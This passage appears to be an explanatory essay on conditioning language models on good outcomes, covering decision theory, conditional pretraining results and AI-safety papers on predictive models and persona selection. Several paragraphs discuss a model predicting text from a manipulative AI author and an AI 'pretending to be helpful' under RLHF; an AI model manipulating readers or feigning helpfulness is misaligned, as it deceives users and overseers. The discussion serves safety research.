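Philosophers distinguish two rules for choosing under uncertainty that resemble this contrast. Evidential decision theory computes an action's expected utility by conditioning on the action, so it recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory computes expected utility by intervening on the action. Return-conditioned models fit the evidential rule poorly, because an evidential agent conditions on the action to predict the outcome, whereas the Decision Transformer conditions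 on the outcome to predict the action. With a randomly chosen log, an evidential agent would value the ford road at 2 and refuse it.

The comparison works better for an agent that takes average returns from a confounded log. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that evidential calculations need only observational data, which one could collect by recording what similar agents observed, did and received when facing the same decision. A naive calculation from the gauge-reading dispatcher's log would favor the ford. But by the paper's standard these are the wrong records, because the dispatcher observed a gauge that the robot cannot see.

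*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two evidential rules for agents that act repeatedly, one that conditions on the next action and one that conditions on the whole future policy. The corresponding causal rules are equivalent because intervening on later actions provides no extra evidence.

### Language models conditioned on good outcomes

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to text and compared it to the Decision Transformer. They divided documents into sentences or lines, scored each with an automatic test and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. Small models with 124 million parameters then learned to predict the marked text in the ordinary way, and generated new text after a "good" marker.

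Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of a model's output (the probability of toxicity according to a classifier) from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011. The method was also tested on avoiding personal information and on following a style guide for Python code. No other method tested beat it on both the score and general ability in any of the three tasks. Filtering out the bad text did better on code style alone. An advantage of conditional training is that the model still learns from bad text without being asked to produce it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) likewise warns that filtering can leave a model unable to handle unsafe inputs.

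Luck hardly matters here, because text generation is deterministic and each score depends only on the text. Labels that depend on outside facts would be riskier. If the marker meant "accurate", many of the marked sentences would come from people who had looked something up. A model conditioned on that marker could then reproduce their confident tone without the information they had found.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, and during generation a search avoids continuations that are likely to produce the tag. The search thus relies on predicting what a continuation will probably lead to, rather than what usually follows a good label. *Steerable by Design* (2026) continues the approach of Korbak and colleagues and proposes conditional pretraining as a way to control language models robustly.

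*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers much more capable models and treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world produced it. If someone will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably already there yesterday. Similarly, a very good document is evidence about its author. An exceptionally strong chess game would have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022.

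Their main worry is that a developer will ask for a text that people are very unlikely to write, such as a full solution to AI safety. Suppose a human author would produce such a text once in a billion documents and a powerful AI once in a thousand. Even if only one author in 100,000 were a powerful AI, the odds would be 10 to 1 that an AI wrote it. If some of these AIs would write the text to manipulate readers, the model may predict a manipulative text. As with the ford, the developer's request changes the model's estimate of a hidden fact, in this case who wrote the text. Here, though, the harm comes from the output itself, because the model writes what the inferred author would write.

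Hubinger and colleagues recommend prompts that lead the model to predict human work. They see an advantage in Decision Transformers, which let a developer ask for a specific level of reward and so avoid demanding more ability than the task needs. But they consider the method more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when the developer is careless, because such a developer could ask for a reward far above anything in the training data.

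They also ask whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train assistants, is itself a form of conditioning. If training penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions p₀, the ideal result is

p(text) ∝ p₀(text) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is a Bayesian update, with the reward playing the part of evidence. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well it describes real training, which often makes a model's answers less varied than the formula implies. Even if it is accurate, a reward for helpfulness doesn't determine what the model has inferred. "This is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" could both explain the same rewarded answers.

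Later work has focused more on shaping which AI the model predicts than on avoiding such predictions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that language models learn to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They therefore recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of such data in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent, and extra documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment supports the view that a model's expectations about AIs affect how it acts as one, but it did not test requests for superhuman work.

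Douglas and colleagues suggest using the errors of conditioned models to limit the harm a powerful model could do. A developer could choose training data that leave the model mistaken about what it can influence or which long plans it could carry out. According to their results, this protection would weaken as soon as someone retrained the model on the outcomes of its actions.
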